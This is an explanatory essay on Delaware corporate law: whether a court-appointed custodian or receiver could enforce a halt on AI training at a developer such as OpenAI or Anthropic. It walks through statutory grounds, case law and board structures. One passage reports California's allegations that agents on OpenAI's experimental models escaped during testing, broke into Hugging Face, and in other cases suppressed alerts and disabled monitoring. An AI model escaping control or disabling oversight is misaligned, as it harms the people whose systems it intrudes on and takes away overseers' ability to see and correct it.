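# Using a court-appointed custodian or receiver to enforce a halt at an AI company

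## What custodians and receivers do, and why a halt might need one

A custodian is someone a court appoints to exercise some or all of the powers over a solvent corporation. A receiver takes charge of a corporation that is insolvent, dissolved or defying a court order. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, the Court of Chancery appoints both. It hears corporate disputes without a jury and can order parties to act or stop acting, as well as award money. Its judges have used custodians and receivers to resolve disputes between owners, sell companies and wind up defunct ones.

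In principle, a judge could use a custodian or receiver to stop an AI developer from training new models and maintain that halt while the rest of the company goes on working. There is no known case of this. The law on appointments is settled enough to describe with some confidence, but how it would apply to an AI company has to be inferred.

### Who runs a Delaware corporation

Section 141(a) of the Delaware General Corporation Law places a corporation's business and affairs under the direction of its board. Stockholders elect the directors, the directors choose the chief executive and other officers, and the officers direct the staff. Someone who owns half the stock can help vote out a director but cannot order a data center engineer to shut down a job.

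*Delaware Custodians, Receivers and Trustees (Oh My!)*, an article by a Delaware corporate lawyer (Stuhlmiller, 2022), describes how a court can give a board's authority to an outsider. Stockholders, directors or creditors can ask the court to do this when the board cannot or will not act, and in a few other circumstances. The outsider then acts for the corporation, usually for a limited time and on tasks the court defines. The court may let the outsider instruct the company's officers and hire lawyers and advisers, and it often asks for periodic reports. It discharges the outsider when the work is finished.

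Lawyers use the words "custodian" and "receiver" loosely. Under section 226, which FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 226* reproduces as it stood on January 1, 2026, a custodian has all the powers and title of a receiver. But a custodian's job is to continue the business, and the custodian may not liquidate it and distribute its assets unless the court orders otherwise or the company has already abandoned its business.

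A halt may conflict with that default. Managers could argue that a company whose business is training models is not continuing its business if it cannot train. A petitioner could answer that the company still sells access to its existing models, and that the statute lets the court order otherwise. There is no known ruling on the point.

Courts also appoint monitors, special masters and provisional directors, who can look much like custodians and receivers to an outsider. The test that separates these roles is whether the appointee can give employees instructions they must follow.

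| Officer | Usual job | Can this person instruct staff? |
|---|---|---|
| Custodian | Exercises some or all of the powers over a solvent corporation | Yes, as far as the appointment order allows |
| Receiver | Takes charge of an insolvent, dissolved or disobedient corporation | Yes, as far as the appointment order allows |
| Provisional director | Sits on a divided board and votes | No; the board acts by majority |
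| Monitor | Watches the company and reports on its compliance | No |
| Special master | Hears disputes for the judge and recommends rulings | No; only the judge's order binds the company |

Officers with the same title can have very different powers, depending on the appointment order (the court's document naming the officer and fixing the powers, pay and duration). Stuhlmiller contrasts the case of TransPerfect, a company whose two equal owners had deadlocked, with *Giuricich v. Emtrol*. The TransPerfect court gave its appointee broad authority to sell the business. In *Emtrol*, the appointee could only break ties between directors, and the court wanted that person's part in everyday affairs "kept to a minimum". An officer with such limited powers would fail the test above despite having the right title. Conversely, a monitor becomes a manager in substance if a judge orders the company to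 follow the monitor's directions.

Provisional directors matter least here because they are allowed only in close corporations, whose charters cap the number of stockholders at 30 or fewer (FindLaw, *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 352*). A developer with many outside investors and employee stockholders would not qualify.

### Ordering the managers and replacing them

A court usually stops a company from doing something by issuing an injunction, which orders the company and the people who act for it to do or stop doing something. The managers keep their jobs, but if they disobey, the judge can hold them in contempt and fine them or impose other sanctions. When a court appoints a custodian or receiver, it changes who manages the company.

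Suppose a judge orders a developer to stop a large training run. A week later, the chief executive files a sworn statement that the run has stopped. The data centers are still busy, but the same chips also serve customers, so outsiders can't tell whether the training has stopped. The plaintiff suspects that engineers have restarted the run from a saved copy of the model under another project name. With only an injunction, the plaintiff has to go back to court, request documents that the managers control, and persuade the judge that the managers are lying. This could take months, and the run might finish first. A custodian with operating powers can tell the head of infrastructure to open the job records that afternoon, cancel any jobs that violate the order, and dismiss anyone who refuses to cooperate.

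A monitor with full access could carry out the inspection in this story but not the cancellation. If the managers are honest, or if outsiders can easily check the claim, a custodian mainly adds cost and disruption.

A pending lawsuit suggests that checking really is difficult. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which agents running on the company's experimental models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, yet refused to give detailed information on all the incidents it knew of. It also says that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages.

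OpenAI disputes this account. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), its spokesperson said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep sharing information with the attorney general. No court had ruled on the allegations when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reported the suit. But if the state is even partly right, an agency with subpoena power had trouble learning what happened inside a developer's research systems, and a private plaintiff trying to enforce an injunction would probably do no better.

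The same case shows why appointing a custodian may not be enough. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI's position is that it learned of its own loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state also points to an October disclosure by OpenAI that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, as the Associated Press reported. Appointing a custodian removes the problem of managers who hide a training run, but it does much less about a run that the managers themselves have missed, because the custodian inherits the same gaps in monitoring.

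Stuhlmiller describes a potentially heavy burden on a petitioner who asks for this extra power, and in deadlock cases the court generally wants to know that less drastic means have failed. A petitioner who wants a halt should therefore expect to explain why an injunction with a monitor would not be enough. The hypothetical above supplies one explanation, but the petitioner would have to show some reason to distrust the managers.

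### What a halt consists of

From here on, "halt" means a court-enforced stop to specified AI training. Anyone drafting a halt has to choose which computation stops, what may continue, and what ends the halt.

Training is the computation that sets or changes a model's weights, the numbers that make it up. A developer first trains a model on a vast amount of data and then alters the weights again, often through reinforcement learning, in which the system earns rewards for good results. An order that covered only the first stage would leave the developer free to make its existing models considerably stronger. A court might prefer a numerical threshold. In a blueprint for federal regulation, ARI, an AI policy group, uses 10^26 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to determine which developers the regulation would cover. A judge who used a similar number for a halt would also have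 to decide whether to count several smaller runs together, since otherwise the developer could get around the order by splitting up the work.

Most of what may continue during a halt is inference, which means running a finished model to produce outputs. Paying customers depend on it, and their payments keep the company solvent, which matters to a custodian whose default duty is to continue the business. But developers also use inference in their own research, and its outputs can be used to train the next model. ARI separates system development, internal deployment and external usage. A court could use the same categories in its order, stopping development, allowing the external service to continue, and stating explicitly what internal use is allowed.

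The harm people worry about may come from testing rather than training. According to California's account of the Hugging Face attack, agents escaped during testing of experimental models. A halt that stopped changes to the weights but let testing continue would not have prevented the attack.

A halt could end on a set date, when a condition such as an outside evaluator's approval is met, or by a further court order. A promise to stop can leave a lot open, as OpenAI's Charter shows. *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025) quotes a clause in which OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to artificial general intelligence first. The clause has a trigger, but an officer of the court could not carry it out as written because it does not identify which computation would stop or when the company could start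 again.

A missing endpoint also gives the company its best objection. When Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, asked a federal court to hold the company permanently to its founding commitments, OpenAI (2026) replied that the judge would have to police future business decisions "without endpoint or any workable limiting principle". A custodian would handle the daily decisions in the judge's place, which answers part of that objection, but the duration would still be open-ended.

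### Which developers are within reach

Section 226 is a power over Delaware corporations, so a developer's legal home comes before any question about its conduct.

OpenAI is within reach of Delaware's courts. In April 2026, it described its parent as a Delaware nonprofit. That parent, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group PBC, a Delaware public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. The two boards have nearly the same members. According to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical assessment of the company, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the for-profit's board.

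OpenAI's layered structure complicates an appointment. A custodian over the Foundation would hold the Foundation's power over the for-profit company, but a custodian over the for-profit company itself would be closer to the engineers. Many more entities sit below these two. OpenAI's filing in the Musk case lists 21 affiliates as defendants, and all but one are limited liability companies or partnerships. Section 226 covers only corporations, so a custodian would presumably have to reach those affiliates through the parent's ownership rights. An applicant seeking a custodian for a charitable nonstock corporation, such as the Foundation, must also send a copy of the application to Delaware's attorney general within a week of filing, according to FindLaw.

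Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is also a Delaware public benefit corporation. Google's parent Alphabet and Meta listed Delaware as their state of incorporation in their annual reports for 2024. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State. Musk's xAI was a Nevada corporation when it joined his suit against OpenAI in 2024. SpaceX, which has since bought xAI, moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas that year. DeepSeek is Chinese and Mistral is French. A company can leave Delaware with a board resolution and a stockholder vote, so a petitioner would need to check the state's register on the day of filing.

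A stock market listing does not change a company's legal home, but it does change who can ask for a custodian. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had filed confidentially for a listing by June 2026. Section 226 allows "any stockholder" to apply, which after a listing would include anyone who buys a share. That person would still have to prove one of the statutory grounds, which concern deadlock and abandonment, not dangerous research.

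### What people have proposed so far

No known published proposal would place an AI developer under a custodian or receiver, whether to stop training or for any other purpose. People have, however, asked courts and governments for several related measures.

Legislation provides little basis for a halt. *The Law of Stop* (2026) lists the stop provisions in AI laws and commitments in a table, and several entries are empty or narrow. Utah's AI Policy Act of 2024 has no stop provision. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to stop producing and transmitting illegal content, a duty that applies to outputs. Six companies have voluntarily committed to internal controls and outside auditors, but their commitment has no provision for halting anything.

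Some proposals would have the government seek a court order against the existing managers. Under ARI's blueprint, the government could ask a court to block or halt development if transparency and review had failed to prevent a serious threat. California's suit takes the same approach. IBTimes UK lists the relief sought as injunctions, the return of money or property, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but no receiver or monitor.

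Musk came nearest to asking for a receiver, in his suit against OpenAI. *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* (Musk, 2026) called the appointment of a receiver an ordinary remedy when a charity's trustees betray the public trust, and cited a California case in which the court removed a charity's directors and appointed one. But he did not request one. His five requests were for a permanent injunction, two kinds of repayment to the charity, the reversal of OpenAI's restructuring, and the removal of chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, whose successors the boards would have chosen. OpenAI objected, among other things, that California law reserves suits to remove a charity's director to the attorney general, a fellow director or a sufficient number of members. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and he said he would appeal (Associated Press, *OpenAI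 Avoided a Costly Court Loss to Elon Musk*, 2026).

A year earlier, Hedley and colleagues, a group of former OpenAI employees, academics and advocates, had gone to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. They asked for the removal of any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision on restructuring. They also asked the two officials to either oversee governance reforms or appoint an independent body to do so. That body would have been a monitor under the test above, because it would have supervised the reforms with no stated power to instruct staff.

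Other proposals would end the company. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, urged California's attorney general to investigate the OpenAI nonprofit and, if appropriate, seek its dissolution and move its assets to charitable use. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Sanders' office lists a "corporate death penalty" for companies that violate or circumvent the bill's pauses. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, explains this as forced dissolution, in which the company loses its charter and its business ends permanently. A dissolved company might still have a receiver, because Delaware's section 279 lets the court appoint one to finish the company's business. That receiver would dispose of the chips and model weights, possibly by selling them to a buyer who wants to continue training.

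## Getting a custodian appointed for a solvent company

Section 226(a) lets the Court of Chancery appoint a custodian on any of three grounds. The first is that the stockholders are so divided that they have failed to elect directors. The second is that the directors are so divided that they cannot act, the business is suffering or faces irreparable injury as a result, and the stockholders cannot end the division. The third is that the company has abandoned its business and has not taken steps to wind up.

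All of these describe companies that can no longer govern themselves. The main obstacle to using section 226 for a halt is that an AI developer whose directors agree on a dangerous training run can still govern itself.

### Who may apply

Only a stockholder may apply for a custodian, but one share is enough. Delaware requires more of stockholders who want to sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit against the public benefit. Alone or together, they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, $2 million worth if that is less than 2%.

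A regulator, a lender or an advocacy group without shares cannot use section 226. Some people who consider themselves investors in a private AI developer probably can't either. An employee with unexercised options does not yet own stock, and someone who bought in through a pooled fund owns part of the fund, which is the stockholder. Unclear ownership can also defeat a petition. *Chancery Declines to Appoint Custodian for Corporation* (2008) describes *Tanyous v. Banoub*, in which the court refused to appoint a custodian for a company with feuding owners, partly because they had not settled how much of it each held.

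The statute says that the court "may" appoint a custodian, so a petitioner who proves a ground can still be refused. *In re Forum Mobile, Inc* (Laster, 2022) describes how the court spent two decades turning away investors who wanted its help to revive defunct listed companies. One of them had met the technical requirements of a related statute, but the judge refused because the plan would have sidestepped federal securities rules. A judge might refuse for similar reasons if they suspected that a petitioner was using a board dispute as a pretext to impose an AI policy.

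### Stockholders who cannot elect directors

The Delaware Court of Chancery decided *Bentas v. Haseotes* in March 2000. The case involved Cumberland Farms, a chain of convenience stores and gas stations. Four siblings each owned a quarter of the voting stock and sat on the board, and they had split into two pairs. Under the charter, electing a director took a majority of all eight voting shares, or five votes. When the court ordered an election, all four siblings voted for the two who had brought the suit. Every other candidate received only four votes, so no one replaced the other pair, and they stayed on as holdover directors.

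The holdovers argued that the election ground applied only if the stockholders had failed to elect anyone. The court held that it was enough that they had failed to elect a quorum, the number of directors a board needs to act. The holdovers could stop any decision by voting against it or staying away from the meeting. It did not matter that the company was solvent and profitable, because the election ground requires no proof of harm.

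*Miller v. Miller, et al* (Noble, 2009) shows how much easier this makes a petitioner's case. Two brothers owned equal halves of a company with two profitable summer camps in New Hampshire, and they had failed to elect directors for more than five years. Noble found that the brothers' disagreements as directors caused inconvenience at most, so the director ground failed, but the election ground succeeded on the same facts.

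Noble then had to decide whether to appoint anyone. He reasoned that a custodian needs a useful job to do and should have the narrowest powers possible. The brother who had sued wanted to divide or liquidate the company. Noble instead appointed a custodian for two years who could break serious deadlocks, stand in for a brother who became unable to serve, and look for a way to separate the owners.

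In *Bentas*, the court also insisted on a custodian who was independent of both pairs and who would vote for whatever seemed best for the company and its stockholders as a whole. A petitioner who wants a halt could therefore win the appointment of a custodian who then votes to train.

The election ground also depends on an unusual pattern of ownership. Under Delaware's default rule, the candidates with the most votes win, so a company with many stockholders will almost always elect someone. If two blocs tie, the board may be able to break the tie by selling stock. In the Delaware Supreme Court's *Coster v. UIP Companies, Inc* (2023), a stockholder asked for a custodian after a deadlock over electing directors, and the board issued a one-third interest to a long-time employee, which ended both the deadlock and the custodian case. The court upheld the sale because the board had "compelling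 justifications" for it, according to a law firm's memorandum, Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Supreme Court* (2023). AI developers often sell stock to pay for compute, so their boards would have a ready business reason for a sale that also broke a tie.

### Directors who cannot agree

Will (2022), in *Bighorn Ventures Nevada, LLC v. Solis et al*, breaks the director-deadlock ground into three conditions. The board must be unable to get the vote it needs, the deadlock must be injuring the business or threatening it with irreparable injury, and the stockholders must be unable to end the division by voting. Will quotes a treatise that calls the last condition the most limiting, because stockholders can usually break a deadlock.

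The company in *Bighorn* was MovoCash, a financial technology firm with five board seats, one of them empty. Its largest early investor, Bighorn, offered a loan on condition that the founder, Eric Solis, step down as chief executive. The directors split two to two. Bighorn doubled the offer to $600,000, the directors split again, and Bighorn sued the next day.

Will refused to appoint anyone and wrote that it was "not a close call". Bighorn had moved a prospective investor into one of its own seats, then removed him, and was now arguing that this made him ineligible for the empty fifth seat. Will suspected that Bighorn had created the tie to come to court, and Delaware judges do not recognize a deadlock that one side has manufactured. The stockholders could also have filled the seat. They had already cast enough votes to do so at a meeting called with improper notice, and they could hold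 another.

The petitioners in *Kleinberg v. Aharon* (Justia, 2017) met all three conditions. Refael Aharon, the founder of the sewage technology company Applied Cleantech, expected three of the five sitting directors to remove him as chief executive, so he used his right to fill a sixth seat to appoint his brother-in-law. The board then split three to three over a failed joint venture. The stockholders could not break the tie, because a voting agreement fixed who chose each director. Delaware Business Court Insider (2017) traces the problem to an amendment that had expanded the board from five seats to six.

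Aharon argued that his opponents had deliberately created the deadlock. The court found instead that they had lost confidence in him, and that the company, which was probably insolvent already, could not recover while the board was deadlocked. The court appointed a custodian to vote as a seventh director, call meetings and set their agenda. It chose not to order a sale because, with the company's affairs in such disarray, its technology would have sold for only a fraction of its potential value.

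Suppose a developer has promised to pause training when its models reach a certain level of capability. The models reach it, and all seven directors vote to continue. Even if the breach is plain, the board is not deadlocked, because it got the vote it needed. A dissenting director would not change this. In a footnote to *Bentas*, the Delaware Court of Chancery explained that a three-to-one vote is not a deadlock when three votes are enough to act. Evidence of bad faith would not make up for the lack of a deadlock either. Bighorn accused Solis of self-dealing and mismanagement, but Will did not address the accusations because they had little bearing on the request for a custodian.

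The court also has an older power, separate from section 226, to appoint a temporary receiver while a lawsuit is under way. Bighorn asked for this as well. Will called for great caution and cited a 1910 decision that limits the power to cases of gross mismanagement, misconduct or another breach of trust by a company's officers. Under that decision, the officers' misconduct must probably also have made the company insolvent, except in rare cases. A solvent developer whose directors had broken a promise to pause would have to qualify as one of those exceptions.

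The injury condition poses a separate difficulty because it covers only injury to the business. A run that endangers the public meets it only if the danger also threatens the company. The court in *Kleinberg* accepted that damage to reputation, customer relationships and employee morale can count. A developer facing lawsuits over its models' behavior, as OpenAI is in California, might well be suffering such injury.

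But a risk that has not yet materialized is harder to use. One of the brothers in *Miller* argued that traffic to one camp endangered children at the other, who had to cross the access road to reach their sports fields. Noble took the concern seriously but called it speculative, since the camps had operated for decades without such an accident and signs or other traffic controls could reduce the risk. A developer's lawyers could likewise argue that no model has yet caused a catastrophe and that better monitoring would deal with the danger. The petitioner could reply that a first catastrophe might be too large to recover from, but would need evidence about this particular run.

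Delay is also a problem for the petitioner, because a training run could finish before the court rules. Will refused Bighorn's request three weeks after the suit was filed. In *Kleinberg*, where the petitioners won, the court took just over five months, even though it had expedited the case.

### Holders who can replace the directors

At each of the two best-known AI developers organized as Delaware public benefit corporations, one body can choose most or all of the directors. That body can probably end a division on the board, which would defeat a petition based on the division.

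At OpenAI, that body is the OpenAI Foundation. Under the terms that Delaware's attorney general announced when the company restructured in October 2025, the Foundation alone appoints the for-profit company's directors and can remove them. Its safety and security committee can also stop the release of a model. This is narrower than a power to stop training, but a Foundation that wanted a halt could replace directors until the board voted for one. The election ground looks equally unpromising, since the Foundation is the only voter and the vote therefore cannot be tied.

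The Foundation's own board could still be divided. The two boards overlap heavily, so a split over training would probably appear on both. If no majority of the Foundation's directors would vote to replace any of the company's directors, a petitioner could argue that the stockholder with the power to end the division was unable to use it. No known ruling addresses this argument.

A petitioner might instead seek a custodian for the Foundation. It has no stockholders, but for nonstock corporations "stockholder" in Delaware's code generally means "member", so the first question would be who, if anyone, counts as a member.

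At Anthropic, the corresponding body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a class of stock, Class T, that lets the Trust elect and remove some of the directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), that number was to rise from one of five to three. Under ailabwatch's reading of the charter, in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the other two seats go to holders of preferred stock.

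The board has since grown to seven directors, and the Trust can elect a majority of them, according to *Anthropic prepares to give CEO Amodei, other founders supervoting shares*, a press article about the company's planned stock listing. The Trust remains active, and Anthropic (2026) announced a new trustee in January. But the planned founder shares would carry extra votes, so a petitioner would need to read the charter in force on the day of filing.

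If the Trust can still choose and remove four of the seven directors, it can end most board divisions by replacing its own appointees. A tie among the other stockholders over the remaining three seats would not help a petitioner much, because four elected directors would ordinarily form a quorum. The court in *Bentas* found it difficult to imagine appointing a custodian when the stockholders had elected a quorum.

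The Foundation and the Trust can therefore each pursue a halt without a custodian. If they choose not to, their power to replace directors makes it difficult for any other stockholder to get a custodian appointed.

### A three-to-three vote on a training run

Suppose a developer's charter allows a large training run only if four of its six directors approve, and the directors vote three to three. The charter then forbids the run, so the directors who wanted a halt already have one.

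A stockholder who wants the run to proceed could now petition for a custodian. The statutory test is whether the directors can obtain "the required vote", and they can't. If the court appointed a custodian to vote as a seventh director, as it did in *Kleinberg*, the custodian could cast the fourth vote in favor and end the halt.

The directors opposed to the run would have a good argument that the charter, by requiring four votes, places the burden on those who want to train, so a failure to get those votes is a decision not to train. They could add that a single failed vote does not show that the board is unable to manage the company. But a footnote in *Bentas* suggests that a custodian would be warranted where a supermajority rule leaves even a properly elected quorum unable to act. The court was discussing the election ground, but a petitioner could argue that the same reasoning applies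 to a divided board.

If the default is reversed, so that a run continues unless four directors vote to stop it, the same three-to-three vote leaves the chips running. The stockholder who wants a halt then has to go to court.

| | Four votes needed to start the run | Four votes needed to stop the run |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a 3–3 vote | No run | The run continues |
| Who would want a custodian | A stockholder who favors training | A stockholder who favors a halt |
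| Injury to the business that this person must prove | Lost customers, funding or market position | Legal liability, lost trust or similar damage |
| What the custodian's vote could do | Start the run | Stop the run |
| Who benefits while the case is pending | Opponents of the run | Supporters of the run |

The supporters of training would probably find injury easier to prove. Lost contracts and delayed investment show up in a company's accounts, whereas the petitioner seeking a halt may have to rely on predictions about a model that does not exist yet. Delay increases the difference between the two rules. If the case took as long as *Kleinberg*, the first rule would halt training for five months and the second would allow it to continue for five months, however the custodian eventually voted.

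Under either rule, the custodian would have to vote on the merits. Under *Bentas*, the custodian should look to the interests of the company and its stockholders, and may leave minor ties unbroken. At OpenAI, the 2025 terms require the for-profit's directors to consider only the company's mission when deciding safety and security questions. A custodian with a director's vote would presumably have to do the same, which could favor a halt more than the usual standard would.

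### An abandoned business

Forum Mobile had used five names and tried several lines of business, including printer ink and telecommunications. Delaware had declared it void in 2014 for failing to file reports or pay taxes. Its only valuable asset was a stock that could still trade. The investment firm Synergy asked the court to appoint its own president as custodian so that he could revive the company and merge it with a private business that wanted public stockholders.

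Laster accepted that Forum had abandoned its business but denied the petition. He held that under section 226(b), a custodian appointed on the ground of abandonment may only liquidate the company's affairs, distribute its assets and end its existence.

A developer in the middle of a training run has not abandoned its business. *Forum Mobile* does not support the possible argument that a public benefit corporation abandons its business when it ignores its stated benefit, because Forum had no operations at all. The abandonment ground would also be hard to apply to a developer that had stopped training but still sold access to its existing models.

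Getting a custodian appointed could also defeat the petitioner's purpose. A custodian whose only task is to wind up the company would have to dispose of the chips and model weights, just as a dissolved company's receiver would. A halt requires someone who can hold those assets without using them, which such a custodian cannot do for long.

### Consent written into a charter

A developer that wanted its pause commitment to be binding might add a charter clause allowing any stockholder to ask the court for a custodian if the company broke the commitment. The clause would also give the company's consent in advance. No known Delaware authority settles whether the court could appoint a custodian on this basis alone.

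Section 226(a) does not list a broken charter promise among the grounds for appointing a custodian, which weighs against appointing one for that reason. The legislature did allow something similar for close corporations. As Laster notes, their charters can give a stockholder the right to have the company dissolved, and section 352 lets the court appoint a custodian when a stockholder has that right. A judge could infer that other corporations do not have this option. Parties also usually can't give a court a power it lacks by agreement.

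The best argument in favor is that Delaware judges generally respect the rules owners set for themselves. Laster cites *In re Seneca Investments*, where the abandonment ground applied to a limited liability company because its owners had agreed that corporate law would govern it. But Delaware gives owners of limited liability companies unusual freedom of contract, and the *Seneca* agreement adopted an existing ground rather than creating a new one.

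A more modest charter clause might help with the evidence by recording the stockholders' agreement that breaking the pause commitment would cause irreparable injury to the business. Delaware judges often give weight to clauses like this in commercial contracts when someone asks for an injunction. In the TransPerfect case, the two sides stipulated that the stockholders could not elect new directors, so the petitioner did not have to prove it. The clause would not help against a united board, however, because the petitioner would still have to prove a deadlock.

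The founders could also give equal numbers of board seats to two groups that disagree about safety, so that the board is likely to tie. The voting agreement in *Kleinberg* had this effect, and the court treated the resulting deadlock as real. But a judge might treat a deadlock designed to bring in the court differently from a genuine disagreement, especially after *Bighorn*.

A developer could also name a private decision-maker. In *Miller*, the brothers' father gave his lawyer one share and the job of settling the brothers' disputes, and the arrangement lasted until the lawyer died. Noble gave some weight to this history when he appointed a custodian to do much the same work. Section 141(a) allows a charter to give some of the board's powers to another person, so a developer could authorize an outsider to stop a training run without anyone petitioning a court. But an engineer who ignored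 the outsider would be violating the charter, not a court order, and someone would have to sue before a judge could punish the disobedience.

The board and stockholders could remove any of these clauses by amending the charter, unless the amendment also required the consent of someone they did not control.

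## Getting a receiver appointed for insolvency or disobedience

A petitioner who cannot show that the directors are divided may still be able to get a receiver. Section 291 lets the Court of Chancery appoint one for an insolvent corporation, and section 322 lets it appoint one for a corporation that has not obeyed a court order on time.

Section 291 is of little use against a developer that can still raise money. Section 322 is much better suited to enforcing a halt, but it applies only after a Delaware court has ordered the company to stop training. Getting that order is likely to be harder than getting the receiver appointed.

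### Applying as a creditor or stockholder

Any creditor or stockholder may apply under section 291, so a lender who cannot seek a custodian can seek a receiver. Delaware judges have read "creditor" broadly. According to *Appointing Receiver to an Insolvent Corporation Under Section 291 of the DGCL*, an article by the law firm Fox Rothschild, they have accepted people with damages claims for breach of contract, and holders of bonds that were not yet due but on which the company had missed interest payments. The terms of a bond issue can limit the holders' right to apply. An AI developer's creditors would presumably include a cloud provider with an unpaid bill, and perhaps a business partner to whom the developer had contractually promised to pause training.

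Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XI. Insolvency; Receivers and Trustees*, a section 291 receiver takes charge of the company's assets and business. The receiver may do anything necessary or proper that the corporation could do, for as long as the court thinks it necessary. Stopping a training run should fall within those powers. Proving that the company is insolvent is the difficult part.

### Proving insolvency

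Under *In re Geneius Biotechnology, Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2017), a company is insolvent if it meets either the balance-sheet test or the cash-flow test. It meets the balance-sheet test if its debts exceed its assets and it has no reasonable prospect of carrying on successfully despite the shortfall. It meets the cash-flow test if it cannot pay its debts as they fall due in the usual course of business.

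The applicant must prove insolvency by clear and convincing evidence, which is a higher standard than the "more likely than not" standard used in most civil cases. According to Fox Rothschild's *Establishing Insolvency Under Section 291* (2014), the court will refuse if it has any doubt, or if the company has recovered since the application. An investor who wanted training to continue could therefore defeat an application by investing enough money to make the company solvent before the judge ruled.

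A court may decline to appoint a receiver even when a company is clearly insolvent. The applicant must also show that the appointment would do some good or prevent some harm, and that this benefit outweighs the damage a receiver could do. Montgomery-Reeves describes an earlier case, *Pope Investments v. Benda Pharmaceutical*, in which the company had defaulted on several obligations and had current debts of more than $29 million. The court found the company insolvent but did not appoint a receiver, because it saw no emergency and no useful purpose for one.

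Geneius was a start-up working on T-cell treatments for cancer. It had raised $10 million in 2015, including about $2 million from the hedge fund Empery, and had never made a profit. Empery's managing partner left the board in January 2017 after long arguments with the founder, Alfred Slanetz, about how to raise more money. Empery applied for a receiver in April, when Geneius had about $2,500 in its checking accounts and owed about $605,000.

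Montgomery-Reeves refused to appoint a receiver. Geneius claimed about $890,000 in assets, nearly all of it lab equipment, materials and research money held at a Swedish institute. Both sides agreed that its intellectual property was worth more than any of these assets, but Empery offered no valuation of it. The only figure in evidence was $31 million, from an internal Empery document that Empery called irrelevant.

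The cash-flow test was a closer question, since Slanetz admitted that Geneius could not pay all its invoices. But the company was still paying its rent, its staff and the bills necessary to stay open. Slanetz had lent it $78,000 without interest and promised more, and the board had cut the full-time staff to three people on roughly the minimum wage. Montgomery-Reeves found no evidence that the company had defaulted on a loan or would be unable to raise capital later.

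She treated the case as a disagreement over how to run the company and quoted a 1953 ruling that differences of opinion over business policy do not justify a receiver. The National Law Review likewise concludes that stockholders cannot use section 291 to settle disputes over strategy. A stockholder who thinks an AI developer should stop training also has a dispute over strategy, however serious the reasons.

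Will also considered section 291 in the MovoCash case. Bighorn argued that the company could not afford a large payment due to its card processor on December 30, and that it would collapse if the processor cut it off. The founder had told the board he expected to reduce the company's unpaid bills by more than $500,000 by the end of November and to find new funding. Will refused to appoint a receiver on this ground as well.

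### A receiver for an insolvent hospice

Parsons (2012), in *Badii v. Metropolitan Hospice, Inc*, granted an application under section 291. The company ran a hospice in Atlanta and owed the IRS about $1.9 million. Its advisers had a plan to move the business to a new company, which would pay the IRS about $54,000 for the furniture, equipment and cars. The IRS seemed willing to release the whole debt in return.

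The owners agreed on that, but not on who should control the new company. Sousan Badii, a co-founder, had owned 52% of the stock, but under a shareholders' agreement her shares lost their votes when she died. This left Errol Duncan in control with 30%. Under Duncan's plan, her estate would receive nonvoting stock in the new company, or nothing if it refused to sign his terms. The estate wanted an auction instead.

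Both sides had stipulated that the hospice was insolvent, so Parsons only had to decide whether a receiver would help. He found that the IRS might lose patience and that the board had refused any version of the deal that did not keep Duncan in control. A receiver would cost money and take time to review the plan. But the receiver could settle the tax debt first and deal with control afterward, and the estate would have less reason to sue over a neutral person's decisions. Parsons told the receiver to work in that order, then try to resolve the other claims and recommend to the court what to do next.

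A receiver at an AI developer could likewise stop a training run at once and leave the owners' other disputes for later. But everyone in *Badii* wanted the tax deal, which clearly made the company more valuable. Parsons weighed benefit and harm to the company's creditors and stockholders, and many of an AI developer's creditors and stockholders would expect a halt to cost them money. As with a board deadlock, a danger to the public would not by itself justify appointing a receiver.

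Neither case moved quickly. The court took nearly eight months to decide *Geneius*, which it had expedited, and nearly 13 months to decide *Badii*.

### A developer that loses billions

A hypothetical developer spends $10 billion a year more than it earns, but it has $15 billion in the bank, pays its cloud bills on time, and has investors ready to buy $20 billion of new stock. This is the situation in which a petitioner might be most tempted to call a developer insolvent.

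The company spent more in a year than it earned, but this loss does not show that it has missed a payment or is about to. Under the cash-flow test, the developer can pay its bills from its savings and the new investment, and next year's compute bill is not yet due. Montgomery-Reeves gave weight to Slanetz's bare promise to keep funding Geneius, so a judge would probably give more weight to a signed agreement with investors.

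The balance-sheet test is no easier for the petitioner. Stockholders get only what is left after a company pays its debts. If well-informed investors are paying billions for a stake in the company, they evidently think its assets are worth more than it owes, and the petitioner would have to prove them wrong.

The company's accounts would not be enough to prove insolvency. According to Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Denies Receivership Petition For Failure To Prove Insolvency*, a law firm's note on *Geneius*, a petitioner needs evidence of the assets' actual value when they may be worth more than the books show. Model weights are a good example because their value depends on what a buyer would pay, not on what the accountants have recorded. The petitioner would need an expert to value the weights, and the company's own experts would have better information.

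A planned stock listing, such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's, makes it hard to prove that the company has no reasonable prospect of continuing, even though the listing has not yet raised any money.

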